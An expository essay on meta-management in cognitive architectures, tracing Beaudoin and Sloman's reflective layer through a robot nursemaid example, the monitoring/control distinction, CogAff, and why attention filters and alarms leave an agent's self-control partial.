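# Meta-management in agents: how a system monitors and steers its own processes, and why its control stays partial

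## What a reflective layer is and what total control would mean

Meta-management is the part of an agent's internal organisation that observes, evaluates and changes the agent's own thinking. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts in them to pursue a goal, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The cognitive scientist Luc Beaudoin coined the term while working on his 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, and he developed the idea with his supervisor, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman. Psychologists study much the same ability as metacognition, and many AI researchers call it metareasoning. Readers use it when they notice that they haven't taken in the last two pages and go back to reread them. People also use it when they decide to stop worrying about tomorrow's interview, though they often keep worrying anyway. Theorists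 disagree about whether such failures are a flaw of human brains or unavoidable in any comparable agent.

### A robot with too much to watch

*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes a useful test case, a robot nursemaid that stands outside a nursery and looks after the robot babies wandering around inside. The babies can fall into the ditches surrounding the nursery, run out of battery, fall ill, or get hurt by other babies, which start hitting each other when an area becomes crowded. The nursemaid cannot move, so it relies on nannies, simple mobile robots that report what they see and carry babies around on its orders. Although the nannies are separate machines, Beaudoin and Sloman treat them as the nursemaid's senses and limbs, so the whole arrangement models a single mind.

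In one short episode they describe, the nursemaid learns of two problems at about the same time: one area holds too many babies, and a baby's battery is low. It first deals with the crowding by ordering a nanny to move a baby next door. It has just started on the battery problem when it infers that an older baby is missing. It stops to ask every nanny for a view of its area, sets itself a reminder to send out a search if the baby stays missing, and returns to the battery problem. It then has one nanny take the baby with the low battery to the recharging point, and another move a different baby out of that area to avoid overcrowding. Throughout this time, a second baby's battery is running down, and the nursemaid does not attend to it.

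The episode depends on the nursemaid's architecture, meaning what each of its information-processing parts does, what it can read and what it can change. The architecture is concurrent, so several processes run at once, and each can change things while another is still working. The nursemaid discovers the missing baby in the middle of planning because its monitoring of the nursery doesn't stop when planning starts. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) gives a general argument for building agents this way. A waking animal's senses and muscles stay in continuous contact with the world, even while a central process is deciding what to do. The familiar picture of a repeating cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting therefore gets the structure wrong. A single processor is enough for concurrency, because it can share its time among many processes while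 most of the state of each one stays in memory between its turns.

Some of the processes are reactive, meaning that they respond as soon as their trigger occurs, without first comparing alternatives. For example, when a baby comes within a set distance of a ditch, the nearest nanny sends a signal, which is stronger the closer the baby is. Reactive processes are fast, and many can run side by side because each has its own machinery. Sloman (1996) points out in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* that their weakness shows up in situations for which the agent has no ready-made response.

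Those require deliberative processes, which build descriptions of possible actions or explanations, compare them and select one. This lets the agent test options without carrying them out. The nursemaid has eight kinds of command, so there are 8⁵, or 32,768, possible sequences of five commands, even before counting the choices of nanny and baby. Testing these sequences on real babies would be slow and would kill some of the babies. But unlike reactive processes, deliberation uses one general-purpose workspace for every problem, so the nursemaid can work out only one plan at a time.

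Something must therefore settle what deliberation works on, and for how long. Ingrand and Georgeff, who developed an architecture for agents that must reason under time pressure, counted this among the hardest problems in designing such agents. Suppose the nursemaid is looking for a way to fit a fourth injured baby into an infirmary that can properly take only three. Every plan fails, and it keeps looking, though each step of the search may be sensible. The nursemaid needs a process that monitors the search itself, detects that it has run too long without a result, and stops it or switches to a cruder method. The reflective layer is the set of mechanisms that do this, whether or not they form a separate module. Sloman's standards for such a layer include not wasting time on problems that turn out to be unsolvable and not using a slow method where a faster one is available.

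In a recent essay, *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, Beaudoin distinguishes management from meta-management by what is being monitored. Management includes planning, scheduling and following a plan's progress towards its objective, so a planner can check whether the baby has reached the infirmary without using the reflective layer. Meta-management monitors and regulates how management is carried out. The 1991 nursemaid already had some meta-management. Its design called for a scheduler that could suspend one line of planning in favour of another, and for what Beaudoin and Sloman called meta-motivators, standing preferences about deliberation itself, such as solving urgent problems quickly.

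### Monitoring and control

Noticing that a search has run too long is a different operation from stopping it. The standard account of the difference comes from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object level, where processes deal with the task, and a meta level, where processes deal with the object level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and changes the meta level's picture of what is happening. In control, information flows down and changes the object level by starting, continuing or ending an activity. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking.

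The nursemaid's object level is its planning about babies, and the babies themselves are outside both levels. A report that the infirmary plan has used up its time is an example of monitoring, and the instruction to drop the plan is an example of control.

Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and the reverse, a mechanism that issues instructions but gets no information back. Because control alone yields no information about the object level, they treat monitoring as a logically independent component that has to be added. They also require the meta level to contain a working model of the object level, which monitoring keeps up to date. The object level has no model of the meta level. When two systems inform and influence each other on equal terms, as two department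 heads might when discussing their departments, neither counts as meta to the other.

The same division appears in AI. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja define their subject as the introspective monitoring of reasoning and the meta-level control that follows from it. Sloman prefers Beaudoin's term "meta-management" because "management" suggests control as well as observation, whereas "metacognition" can sound like self-knowledge alone.

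Writers who share this vocabulary disagree about whether the top level is in charge. Nelson and Narens call monitoring and control "dominance relations", which suggests that it is. In Sloman's *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), the reactive, deliberative and reflective layers run concurrently and do not form a simple dominance hierarchy. The two positions are partly compatible, because an object-level process can interrupt the layer above it without having any model of that layer. The asymmetry that Nelson and Narens describe concerns which level represents the other, and it does not settle which level prevails.

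### How the idea developed

The subject began with interruption. In 1967 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a mind that attends to one thing at a time but has many needs, some of them sudden, must have a mechanism for interrupting itself. He also held that such a mind must often settle for good-enough solutions. Beaudoin and Sloman built on both points, and on Sloman's earlier work, when they described an agent with many independent motives, limited resources and activities that can always be interrupted.

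A year after Simon's paper, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, discussed machines that contain models of themselves. A machine that can model and regulate its own workings could, it seems, also regulate that regulation, and so on. Sloman cites Minsky's paper for the observation that layers of control can be added without limit in principle but not in practice.

In 1981, Sloman and Monica Croucher brought Simon's line of thought into robotics with *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*. They meant the title literally. Sloman, who acknowledges a large debt to Simon on this point, thought emotions were bound up with the mechanisms that control thought and behaviour, so a robot with the right mechanisms would be liable to them too. There was still no account of the part of the agent whose control gets disturbed. Sloman says Beaudoin first drew his attention to aspects of the need for such a layer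 and named it meta-management. Beaudoin's 1994 thesis analysed some of its requirements. Sloman then made it the third layer of his proposed architecture for the human mind, with a caption stating that the layers and the fast alarm mechanisms all operate at once and that "none is in total control".

### Four conditions

To test that claim, we can define total control as the ability to observe every internal process accurately and to stop or redirect it before it takes effect. This definition combines four conditions, each of which can fail separately.

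Total control requires coverage, meaning that the layer must reach every process, including its own. This threatens a regress, since each monitor would seem to need a monitor of its own. Sloman argued in 1996 that the reflective layer can turn its methods on itself, so no further kind of layer is necessary. This avoids an endless stack of new subsystems but doesn't secure coverage, because each act of self-monitoring is another process that would need monitoring. Sloman thought that monitoring everything was probably difficult or impossible. He also noted that some processes may have to run so fast on dedicated circuits that the layer can't inspect them.

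The condition of accuracy is that the layer must also correctly read whatever it reaches. Sloman suggested that special circuits might pass summaries of the fast processes upwards. Summaries leave things out, and he compared the layer to senior managers in a large organisation, whose information is incomplete and possibly misleading. Even if people can't be wrong about how things seem to them, they can still misread their own processes. Sloman compares this to a voltmeter, which can't be wrong about what voltage it reports but can be wrong about the actual voltage. Nelson and Narens describe an earlier experiment by Nelson and a colleague in which students studied each item on a list for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure of recalling it. They recalled 49 per cent on the test. The students had full control over how long they studied but seem to have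 misjudged what they had learned, although Nelson and Narens allow that motivation may have played a part.

Total control would require the reflective layer to notice each process, decide what to do about it and deliver an instruction before the process takes effect. When a nursemaid finds a baby at the edge of a ditch, her design lets the signal interrupt planning immediately, without assessing it first. Beaudoin and Sloman accept that the mechanism governing such interruptions will make mistakes because it has to be quick. A reflective layer could review each interruption before letting it through, but sometimes the baby would fall into the ditch before the review was finished. Reviewing the interruption afterwards may well improve the next response through learning, but total control would also require controlling the current one.

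Finally, the layer must have authority, meaning that the process does what the layer instructs. The spylike monitor might see everything accurately and in time without having any authority to change it. The anxious interviewee has a milder form of this problem. They know that they are worrying and that it does no good, but they keep worrying. Beaudoin calls such states perturbance, which *Mental Perturbance* (2020) explains as the influence of insistent motives or alarms on executive processes when reflective processes have difficulty suppressing that influence.

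Monitoring, in Nelson and Narens's sense, has to provide coverage and accuracy. Control has to provide authority, and timing depends on both monitoring and control. Improving one of these conditions can also worsen another. For example, a fuller reading of a process generally takes longer, so an agent that gains accuracy may respond later.

Total control is also different from success. The nursemaid could govern its own thinking perfectly and still lose a baby, because its nannies can't see through walls. With poor control, it might still get through a quiet afternoon without an accident. So neither mistakes nor good results alone show whether the reflective layer was in control.

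People fall well short of total control, and there are four main views of what this means. Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, argues that an agent with many changing motives, living in a world it can only partly predict, needs mechanisms that run side by side. On his view, partial control is a by-product of this design, because the mechanisms can disturb one another. On an economic view, partial control is rational because supervision takes time and effort that the agent could often use better elsewhere. Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, describe human meta-reasoning as a "cobbled-together skill", a collection of strategies that people pick up from experience and culture, so on their view partial control is a sign that no separate layer does the controlling. Kennedy, in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*,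 treats the vulnerability of any single monitor as a reason to distribute the job among several that watch and repair each other.

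## What an agent needs to monitor, categorise, evaluate and control itself

An agent can act, plan and learn without a reflective layer, and in 1996 Sloman conjectured that many animals do. His case for adding one starts from a side effect of learning. An agent that needed its only deliberative workspace to carry out an old plan couldn't work on a new problem at the same time. Sloman suggested moving finished solutions into the agent's reactive part, where they can run while the agent deliberates about something else. People seem to do this when they learn to drive, sight-read music or program fluently.

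The environment of a deliberative process includes the agent's own internal state, which changes each time the agent stores a solution as a routine. A newly built nursemaid has no stored routines, so it has to work out every plan from scratch. After a year it has hundreds, and planning from scratch is often a waste of time. Always using a stored routine would also be a mistake, because some date from before the nursery's layout changed. A deliberative mechanism can therefore become as rigid as a reactive one, and a planner that only considers babies and nannies cannot detect this.

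In 2008 Sloman gave another argument, which doesn't depend on learning. It is often simpler to build several control modules, each suited to one kind of situation, and a further module that tracks the situation and switches between them, than to build a single mechanism that copes with every circumstance. Without that extra module, each of the others would have to keep testing whether it should still be running and, if not, which module should take over. Cox and Raja had written that limited rationality, the shortage of time and computing power for finding the best answer, drives much of the research on metareasoning. Sloman thought that layered control was an older and more general requirement, which evolution "discovered" millions of years ago. If he is right, faster processors will not make a reflective layer redundant. But his argument only establishes a need for some kind of supervisor,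 which could be a very simple switch between modules, much simpler than what an agent needs to examine its own reasoning.

### Monitoring

*SIM AGENT*, Sloman and Poli's 1995 paper about software for experimenting with agents, depicts the reflective layer with its own "inner perception" and "inner action", separate from the agent's perception of the world and action in it. Inner perception requires sensors that pick up the state of other processes. In the simplest sense, any program can do this by checking the contents of a register, a small storage location in the processor. Sloman's 2008 paper sets a higher standard. The self-observing process should run at the same time as the processes it observes and describe fairly high-level states, such as plans and percepts. It should also keep those descriptions in a lasting form that other processes can use for many purposes, whereas an ordinary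 program discards the result of a test after acting on it.

An agent needs lasting records of its thinking because many faults only show up over time. A tenth failed search may look just like the first, and the agent needs a record of the previous nine to tell them apart. Sloman proposed in 1996 that the meta-management layer should record the deliberative mechanism's processes, problems and decisions.

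The records also need links between them. Beaudoin and Sloman describe a nursemaid that discovers that one of its goals no longer matters, because the baby it was trying to save has just died. To act on this discovery, the nursemaid has to find the plans and actions that served the goal, and Beaudoin and Sloman suggest that this may take an index linking actions to motives. They also point out that agents often choose one action to serve several purposes. For example, the nursemaid may be carrying another baby to the recharging point on its way to the dead one. Without an index, it could keep pursuing a goal it has given up, or cancel a trip it still needs to make.

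### Categorisation

Even with a complete log of its internal events, an agent cannot conclude that a search is stuck unless it has the concepts of a search and of being stuck. These are concepts for information-processing states, and the ability to use them is part of what Sloman calls meta-semantic competence. Every control system that acquires and uses information has semantic competence, even if the information is just a changing number. Meta-semantic competence is the ability to represent things that themselves represent something, and to represent what they represent.

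An agent must be able to describe a belief without the description functioning as a belief. Sloman imagines someone who thinks there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. A neighbour can describe both the belief and the goal without believing in fairies or trying to please them. Normally a belief feeds into reasoning and a goal feeds into planning, so the agent needs a way to store the content while blocking these uses. Sloman calls this encapsulation. An agent also needs it for records of its own past. When a nursemaid looks up a goal that it dropped an hour ago, the lookup should not restart the planning.

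The description also has to preserve how the agent represented things at the time. Suppose that at ten o'clock the nursemaid had two goals, to find a missing baby and to recharge a baby whose battery was low. At eleven it learns that these were the same baby. If it then substitutes one description for the other in the ten o'clock record, the record will show that it knew the missing baby was running out of power. Any later review would find that the nursemaid had neglected an emergency, when it had no idea there was one. Philosophers call this problem referential opacity. Swapping two descriptions of the same thing inside a report of what someone believes or wants can make the report false.

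Some logicians deal with the problem by adding special operators for belief to standard logic. Sloman describes building the separation into the architecture instead, so that the agent holds certain information in a special mode. His example is ATT-META, a reasoning system by John Barnden that combines encapsulation with methods for handling uncertainty.

Encapsulation is useful even to an agent that is alone. To plan, the nursemaid must represent a nanny moving a baby when no nanny is actually moving one. Remembering how a room used to look, or asking whether a ditch is empty, also requires content that the agent doesn't treat as a present fact. An agent that deliberates may therefore already have some of the machinery it needs to describe minds.

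This is also why the same concepts may serve for oneself and for others. "It keeps going back to a goal it cannot reach" could describe a colleague today or oneself last week, and Sloman thought that referential opacity raises much the same issues in both cases. He left open whether those issues also arise for one's present beliefs, since some would argue that "I believe the ditch is empty" communicates nothing beyond "the ditch is empty". An agent may not apply the concepts equally well to itself and to others, because it has to work out other agents' states from their behaviour but may have internal sensors for some of its own.

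Evolution or a designer may supply some of these concepts, and Sloman expected agents to develop others. A mechanism that sorts an agent's own perceptual states might produce categories that refer implicitly to the mechanism itself, so the agent could not explain them to anyone else. He suggested that this might give rise to philosophical puzzles about the private qualities of experience. Categorisation can also fail when monitoring works, so that an agent detects a thought but mislabels its origin. People with schizophrenia sometimes classify their own thoughts as coming from outside, and Sloman proposed that this could result from a fault in the mechanisms that assign causes to internal events.

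### Evaluation

After the agent classifies a search as its fourth failure, it still needs a standard for judging whether four is too many. Sloman's 1996 list of generic objectives includes the two standards mentioned earlier, which concern unsolvable problems and needlessly slow methods. It also includes not failing in too many tasks, not letting the achievement of one goal interfere with others, and detecting when actions could share some of their structure, such as when a nanny could run two errands in one trip. None of these objectives is specific to childcare, so they would apply equally well to an agent running a warehouse. Sloman thought genes might determine some of them and the agent might learn others, perhaps by absorbing them from a culture.

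Each standard requires different information. To calculate a failure rate, the agent only needs to count attempts and outcomes. To judge that a method was too slow, it must estimate how long a method it didn't use would have taken. Judging a problem unsolvable is harder still, because a failed search doesn't normally show that no solution exists. The standards can also conflict. For example, an agent could reduce its failure rate by attempting nothing difficult, and the list doesn't weight the standards to prevent this.

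In *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, Beaudoin extends evaluation to long-term patterns in an agent's thinking, such as whether it habitually neglects important projects or repeats the same kind of error. He connects this with the psychologist Keith Stanovich's distinction between intelligence and rationality. Beaudoin takes intelligence to concern what an architecture can do, and rationality to concern whether it uses those abilities appropriately. An agent with an excellent planner but poor standards for when to plan would be intelligent in this sense but still behave irrationally.

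Evaluation also makes new kinds of motive possible. Sloman held that only an agent able to monitor, assess and change its own high-level processes could want to be an honest and generous person, because that desire is partly about how the agent itself works.

### Control

To control other processes, the layer needs operations that can change what they do. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish three possible results of interrupting an activity: the agent may modify, suspend or abandon it. The layer can also influence what interrupts deliberation by raising or lowering the threshold of an attention filter, which lets a new motive through only if it is insistent enough.

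An agent can also change its methods. Sloman's meta-level module can adjust the settings of a process while it runs, or hand over to a different module. If no existing module is adequate, it can make a new one by copying an older one, editing the copy and specifying when it applies. Sloman cites HACKER, Gerald Sussman's 1975 program that debugged its own procedures, as an early example of a supervisor that changes the mechanism it monitors. A raised threshold can be lowered again within a minute, whereas an edit to a strategy affects every later use of it, so a wrong edit is likely to do more harm.

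An agent can also control itself by postponing a decision, which is particularly useful when some easy action would settle the question. Sloman describes a thirsty person who sees a mug within reach and can't tell whether there is water in it. They could reason about the probability, but it is simpler to stand up and look. Likewise, someone who is unsure whether they are about to walk into the right side of a door frame can aim a little further to the left. In each case, the reflective layer detects that the answer is uncertain and that an available action would make it certain. Sloman thought that agents can often avoid calculating with probabilities in this way. How often must depend on the harm that looking first could cause, since a nursemaid that waits for a second view of a baby near a ditch may let the baby fall in.

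### A planner that keeps returning to an unsolvable problem

Suppose the nursemaid, still trying to fit a fourth injured baby into an infirmary for three, now has a time limit on each search. Its planner spends five minutes on the problem, gives up and turns to other work. But the baby is still hurt, so the motive to treat it soon comes back and the planner starts again. After an hour it has made four attempts, and a baby with a low battery has had to wait through each of them. The time limit doesn't solve this problem, because each search ended within it.

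Monitoring supplies four records, each with a goal, a method, a duration and an outcome. The records may look quite different, because the planner was trying to find a space in the first attempt, to discharge a baby early in the second, and to rearrange the room in the others. Categorisation has to identify all four as attempts to solve the same problem, and to classify the sequence as repetition, since none of them brought a solution any closer. Encapsulation also matters here, because if reading the records reactivated their goals, the review would set off a fifth attempt.

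Evaluation then compares the pattern with the agent's standards. The planner has spent twenty minutes out of sixty without a result and has delayed another urgent goal. The nursemaid can count the places in the infirmary and establish that the problem is unsolvable, which no amount of further searching would have shown. The count also shows that this is only temporary, because a place will become free when one of the three babies recovers.

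This judgement helps the nursemaid choose how to intervene. Abandoning the goal would leave the baby untreated even after a place became free. It is better to suspend the goal, set a reminder for the next discharge and, until then, raise the filter's threshold for this motive, but not so high that it blocks news of the baby getting worse. The nursemaid can also change its strategy to check for a free place before it starts planning, which could keep it from losing time this way again.

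A fault in any one of the four functions could make the nursemaid keep returning to the infirmary. It might have no records, or it might have filed the four attempts as four separate problems. It might have no standard for wasted time, or its order to suspend the goal might have no effect. An observer who saw only the repeated trips could not tell which function was faulty.

### Why the layer gets summaries

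The example assumed that the records were full and correct. Sloman suggests that fast processes may pass only summaries to the reflective layer. If so, many records will be incomplete. These processes are fast because they use dedicated circuits, and reporting every intermediate step to another part of the agent would give those circuits extra work.

A simplified account may be all the layer needs for one job but mislead it in another. Suppose the nursemaid's ditch detector reports only that it has fired and how strongly, which is enough for deciding whether to interrupt planning. If a fault makes the detector fire forty times in a day when no baby is near the ditch, the same reports would make it seem that the ditch had become very dangerous. The nursemaid might then move the babies away from the ditch when it should have repaired the detector.

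Sloman offered this as a possibility and didn't measure how much a given amount of reporting would slow a process. The argument is also stronger for reactive processes than for deliberation, which is slower and already produces explicit descriptions that a monitor could copy. In Sloman's account of learning, moving a practised skill into the reactive part of the agent makes the skill faster and frees the workspace. If he is right about both reporting and learning, the move also puts the skill where the reflective layer can monitor least, so agents should find it hardest to explain how they do the things they have practised most.

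### CogAff, H-CogAff and SimAgent

Sloman and his colleagues at Birmingham gathered these requirements into CogAff (short for "cognition and affect"), a general scheme for describing many possible architectures. It is a grid whose columns are perception, central processing and action, and whose rows are reactive, deliberative and reflective processes. An agent may have only some of the boxes, and these may connect in various ways. An insect, for instance, might have only the reactive row.

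H-CogAff is the version they proposed for humans. Its mechanisms run concurrently in all three rows, and its alarms can affect many of them at once. Perception and action span several rows. A chess player staring at the board uses vision as extra working memory for deliberation, while someone picking up a cup uses it to guide the hand moment by moment. The upper layers seem to develop over many years, and Sloman thought they could come to include several high-level styles of control, which he called "personae".

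H-CogAff is still a sketch, and Sloman himself called his diagram of it "sketchy" in 2008. Beaudoin writes that it should not be treated as a finished or uniquely correct model of the human mind, that it lacks some of what human-like intelligence requires, and that Sloman never made contact with empirical psychology. In 1996 Sloman described his list of internal capabilities as resting on the best available hunches, and held that introspection, on which the theory partly depends, gives no direct insight into most of what goes on in the mind.

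The group did build SimAgent, the toolkit Sloman and Poli described, which lets researchers assemble and compare many different architectures. It divides simulated time into slices. In each slice, all the agents sense their surroundings and do their internal processing before any of them acts, so the order in which the program handles them generally makes no difference. An agent's internal processes can be sets of condition-action rules that communicate through memories inside the agent. Researchers can make perception faster or slower than planning by changing how many rule cycles each gets per slice.

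A rule can test one memory and change another, which is the important feature for a reflective layer. For example, a rule could check the planner's memory for four failed attempts at the same goal and then raise the attention filter's threshold. The rules are stored in memories that the agent can edit, so in principle an agent could extend its own architecture while running. According to Sloman, only Kennedy's work on monitors that repair one another had made use of this by 2008.

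In one of the first experiments with the toolkit, Sloman and Poli simulated a robot in a room, with eight distance sensors and motors that could only accelerate it, and gave it several groups of rules for following the walls. When it had only the rules for avoiding obstacles and following walls, a smaller box inside the room easily distracted it. Adding a rule for approaching distant walls gave much better results, and rules for corners reduced its tendency to overshoot them. Even with all these rules, the robot sometimes got trapped in what they called an "attractor", or went off course after an unusually strong bounce. They suggested further rules that would detect these conditions and override normal behaviour. The robot had no such supervisory rules, so the experiment illustrates the need for them but doesn't test them.

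SimAgent also runs in simulated time, at relative speeds the researcher chooses. It can therefore show what happens when a monitor is slower than the planner it monitors, but not how fast a monitor could run on real hardware.

### A similar list for generative AI

Thirty years after Sloman's 1996 paper, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, proposed four functions for generative AI: self-monitoring, self-evaluation, self-control and self-adaptation. They express the process as a chain:

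u → z → a → hₜ₊₁

Here u is an intermediate product of the system's work, such as a set of draft answers. Monitoring and evaluation turn u into a signal z, a control policy maps z to an action a, and adaptation uses the consequences to update the system's later state h. A language model might draft five answers to a factual question and detect that they disagree. It could treat the disagreement as a sign that it lacks evidence, look for a source, and save a note to search first for similar questions.

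Both lists treat evaluation and control in much the same way. The newer one defines monitoring more strictly, because Ji and colleagues count it as metacognitive only if its results are available for evaluation or control. A confidence score that nothing in the system can use would not qualify. Nelson and Narens's spylike mechanism would qualify only if it passed its information on.

Ji and colleagues treat adaptation as a separate function, whereas Sloman counts editing a strategy for future use as one of the things control can do. Separating adaptation is useful because it distinguishes a system that only corrects its current answer from one that will also do better in future.

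Categorisation is not a separate item in the 2026 list. It happens somewhere between u and z, so it is easy to overlook. Yet it is an important step. Five conflicting answers may mean that evidence is missing, that the question is ambiguous or that a calculation went wrong, and each calls for a different response. The list also has no counterpart to encapsulation. But a language model that stores notes on its earlier goals receives them as text in the same input as its current instructions, so it too needs some way to distinguish a record of a goal from a current goal.

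Ji and colleagues argue that self-regulation also depends on the people and institutions around a system. In their example, an automated system turns down a loan application and could advise the applicant to increase their income by a certain amount. The system has to decide whether to present that advice, qualify it, revise it or withhold it. The higher income might be enough for the classifier to approve the loan, but the advice is useless if the applicant has no realistic way to earn more. Unlike the nursemaid, which acts on its own signals, the loan system may have to pass a warning through a person, who can misread it or trust it too much.

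Their position paper reports no experiments, so like H-CogAff it specifies functions without showing that a system can perform them. They note that self-correction in existing models is fragile and often depends on prompts, separate checking programs or other outside support.

Ji and colleagues also define a stopping point, m*, as the smallest number of further steps after which the output is sufficient for the goal within the constraints of the situation. In the nursemaid's infirmary problem, no number of steps produces a plan that treats the fourth baby in the infirmary while it is full, so m* has no finite value. The planner can stop only if "no place is available at present" counts as a sufficient output. Ji and colleagues list deferring and abstaining among the actions a system may take, but their formula does not set the standard for sufficiency, so the designer or the agent's own evaluation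 has to supply it.

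## Why competing motives and alarms can escape the reflective layer

Some motives reach the planner before the reflective layer can consider them, so a nursemaid's planner could spend the afternoon on the wrong problem even if the nursemaid had good records, sound concepts and sensible standards for judging its own thinking. Sloman and Beaudoin hold that this happens in any agent that looks after several concerns in a changing world, even if every part works as intended.

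### The argument

In 1991 Beaudoin and Sloman listed the features of human motivation that a design would have to reproduce. The list contains most of the premises of an argument for partial control:

1. The agent has several independent motives, and new ones can arise at any moment, whatever it is thinking about.
2. Its deliberation can deal with only a few motives at a time.
3. Events around it sometimes happen too fast for it to deliberate about them.
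4. A filter must therefore settle which motives reach deliberation, and must do so without deliberating.
5. Judging properly how important and urgent a motive is often takes deliberation.
6. So the filter will sometimes admit motives that should have waited, and exclude motives that needed attention at once.

The first premise rules out an agent with one supreme goal from which all its other goals follow. Such an agent could rank each new goal by how much it helped the supreme one, but people have no goal of that kind. Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent's surroundings. Someone playing chess by post has days between moves and can consider every concern in turn, so the argument hardly applies to them. It applies to the nursemaid because a baby can reach a ditch in seconds.

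The reflective layer could do the filtering itself only by deliberating, since it would have to work out what each motive was about and compare it with the current task. That would use up the resource that the filter exists to protect, so this possibility doesn't undermine the fourth premise. *Mental Perturbance* gives the same reason for leaving the filtering to "rough and ready" rules. The reflective layer can set a policy in advance, for example by raising the filter's threshold, but it can't decide each case.

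Either kind of filter error prevents the reflective layer from having total control. A wrongly admitted motive has already interrupted the planner by the time the layer can reject it, and the layer may never detect a wrongly excluded one. The argument doesn't establish how often these errors occur. An agent with good rules in an uneventful environment might make very few.

### What the filter has to estimate

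The theory separates four properties of a motive that people often conflate when they call a desire "strong". One is importance, which is how much the goal matters, either in itself or only as a means to something else. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that a step towards a very important goal may have little importance of its own if other steps would do as well. For example, getting a baby to the recharging point matters a great deal, but which of two nannies carries it there may hardly matter.

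Urgency relates a goal to time, and Beaudoin and Sloman describe two kinds. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency is how much worse the result gets with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day a paper is late. Urgency doesn't always rise steadily. Planting seeds, for instance, becomes urgent and stops being urgent as the seasons change.

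Intensity is a motive's power to drive behaviour, and insistence is its power to interrupt deliberation. Insistence is meant to track importance and urgency, but a fast mechanism assigns it by rule of thumb, so it can be badly wrong. A tax return may be important and urgent without being insistent, which is one reason people forget it. *Mental Perturbance* describes an earworm as an extreme example of something that can be insistent without being important, urgent or intense. A craving in addiction is both insistent and intense, since it captures attention and controls what the person does.

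Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that all motives fit on one scale. A person may be able to rank their health goals and rank their goals for friendships, but have no common measure for comparing a run with a dinner invitation. A filter that compares a single number with a threshold has to treat the two as comparable, so *Mental Perturbance* presents the single number as a simplification. A real filter might use separate rules for different objects and situations. A parent who has learned to see certain situations as dangerous to their child would then notice them whatever else is going on.

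### A loud toy and a half-seen infant

The simplified filter is enough to show the problem in the nursery. Suppose the nursemaid gives every new motive an insistence between 0 and 1, and the filter's threshold is 0.7 (both numbers are invented for illustration). The nursemaid is working out how to get three babies to the recharging point before their batteries fail.

A toy in the nursery starts making a loud noise. Loud noises have often meant trouble, so the motive to investigate gets a score of 0.75 and interrupts the planner. At the same moment, the nursemaid sees an infant near a ditch. Another robot partly hides the infant, so the motive to rescue it gets a score of only 0.6, and the filter blocks it. The nursemaid investigates the noise while the infant moves towards the ditch.

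Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let the infant's motive through. But suppose ten motives a minute then pass the filter, and the planner needs five seconds to assess each one. Assessment would take 50 seconds of every minute, leaving ten for planning. A plan that needs one minute of thought would take six minutes to finish, while the three batteries kept running down. At twelve motives a minute, the nursemaid would have no time to plan.

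No threshold can admit the infant and keep out the toy, because the toy has the higher score. Correcting this ranking error would require a closer look at both. The nursemaid could shorten each assessment to two seconds, reducing the total to 20 seconds a minute, but two seconds may not be enough to tell an infant from a shadow.

A rule that always admits news of a baby near a ditch would solve this case. Evolution, learning or a designer can supply many such rules, and they probably account for much of a good filter's success. But they only cover dangers that somebody has foreseen or that the agent has met before. Each rule also adds interruptions, since babies in a nursery bounded by ditches will often be near one.

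The threshold also has to vary with what the agent is doing. *Mental Perturbance* describes a hypothetical hungry robot that detects a rare source of energy while under attack by another agent. Its threshold is so high during the attack that the motive to approach the energy source may not get through, which is usually desirable. But the same high threshold would make the robot likely to miss a second emergency that started during the first.

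### Alarms

An alarm can change many processes at once, even before a motive has formed, whereas a filter only controls whether a motive reaches deliberation. In H-CogAff, alarms can make a person more vigilant, make their deliberation more or less careful, or shift their thinking to a more concrete or more abstract level. They can also activate the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action.

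Some alarms respond to something the agent perceives, such as an angry glare. Others respond to the agent's own thinking, as when someone making a plan suddenly realises that it could have a disastrous side effect. Thinking carefully therefore doesn't prevent alarms, because it can set them off.

An alarm is fast because it matches patterns without working out what is really happening, so it will produce false positives, where it fires without good reason, and false negatives, where it stays silent in a real emergency. As another invented example, suppose the ditch detector handles 10,000 glimpses a day, ten of which show a baby about to fall. If it fires at nine of those ten and at 1 per cent of the harmless glimpses, it raises about 109 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. A stricter detector might raise only ten false alarms but catch only six of the ten falls.

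A false alarm interrupts the nursemaid's planning for a few seconds, but a baby may die if the detector misses a fall. A sensible designer would therefore choose the looser setting and accept that most of the detector's interruptions will be pointless.

### Motives that come back

Most of these errors are brief. The planner looks at the toy, finds it harmless and goes back to work. A harder problem arises when a motive keeps returning after the agent has rejected or postponed it. This is perturbance, a state in which motives or alarms would go on influencing executive processes even if the reflective layer tried to stop them. Executive processes include both deliberation and the reflective layer itself, so a persistent worry can take up some of the capacity a person needs to control it.

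The six premises explain why a motive can get an agent's attention uninvited, but they don't fully explain why it returns after the agent has dismissed it. To explain that, the theory also relies on the mechanisms that generate motives and assign their insistence being reactive. They run independently of the executive processes, and a decision to think about something later doesn't switch them off.

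An agent is better protected from its own mistakes if its reflective layer lacks such a switch. If the nursemaid could silence every motive concerning a ditch it had judged safe, nothing would warn it when that judgement was wrong. This doesn't justify any particular amount of resistance to an agent's own decisions, though, and people who lie awake for hours over a remark they made at dinner seem to have more than they need.

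Perturbance is a disposition, so it can exist without showing, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. A bereaved person absorbed in a film may not think about the death for an hour, but they are still in a state of perturbance if the thoughts would intrude as soon as the film ended and would resist efforts to put them aside. The definition also covers someone newly in love who has never tried to think about anything else, because it depends on how hard it would be to stop.

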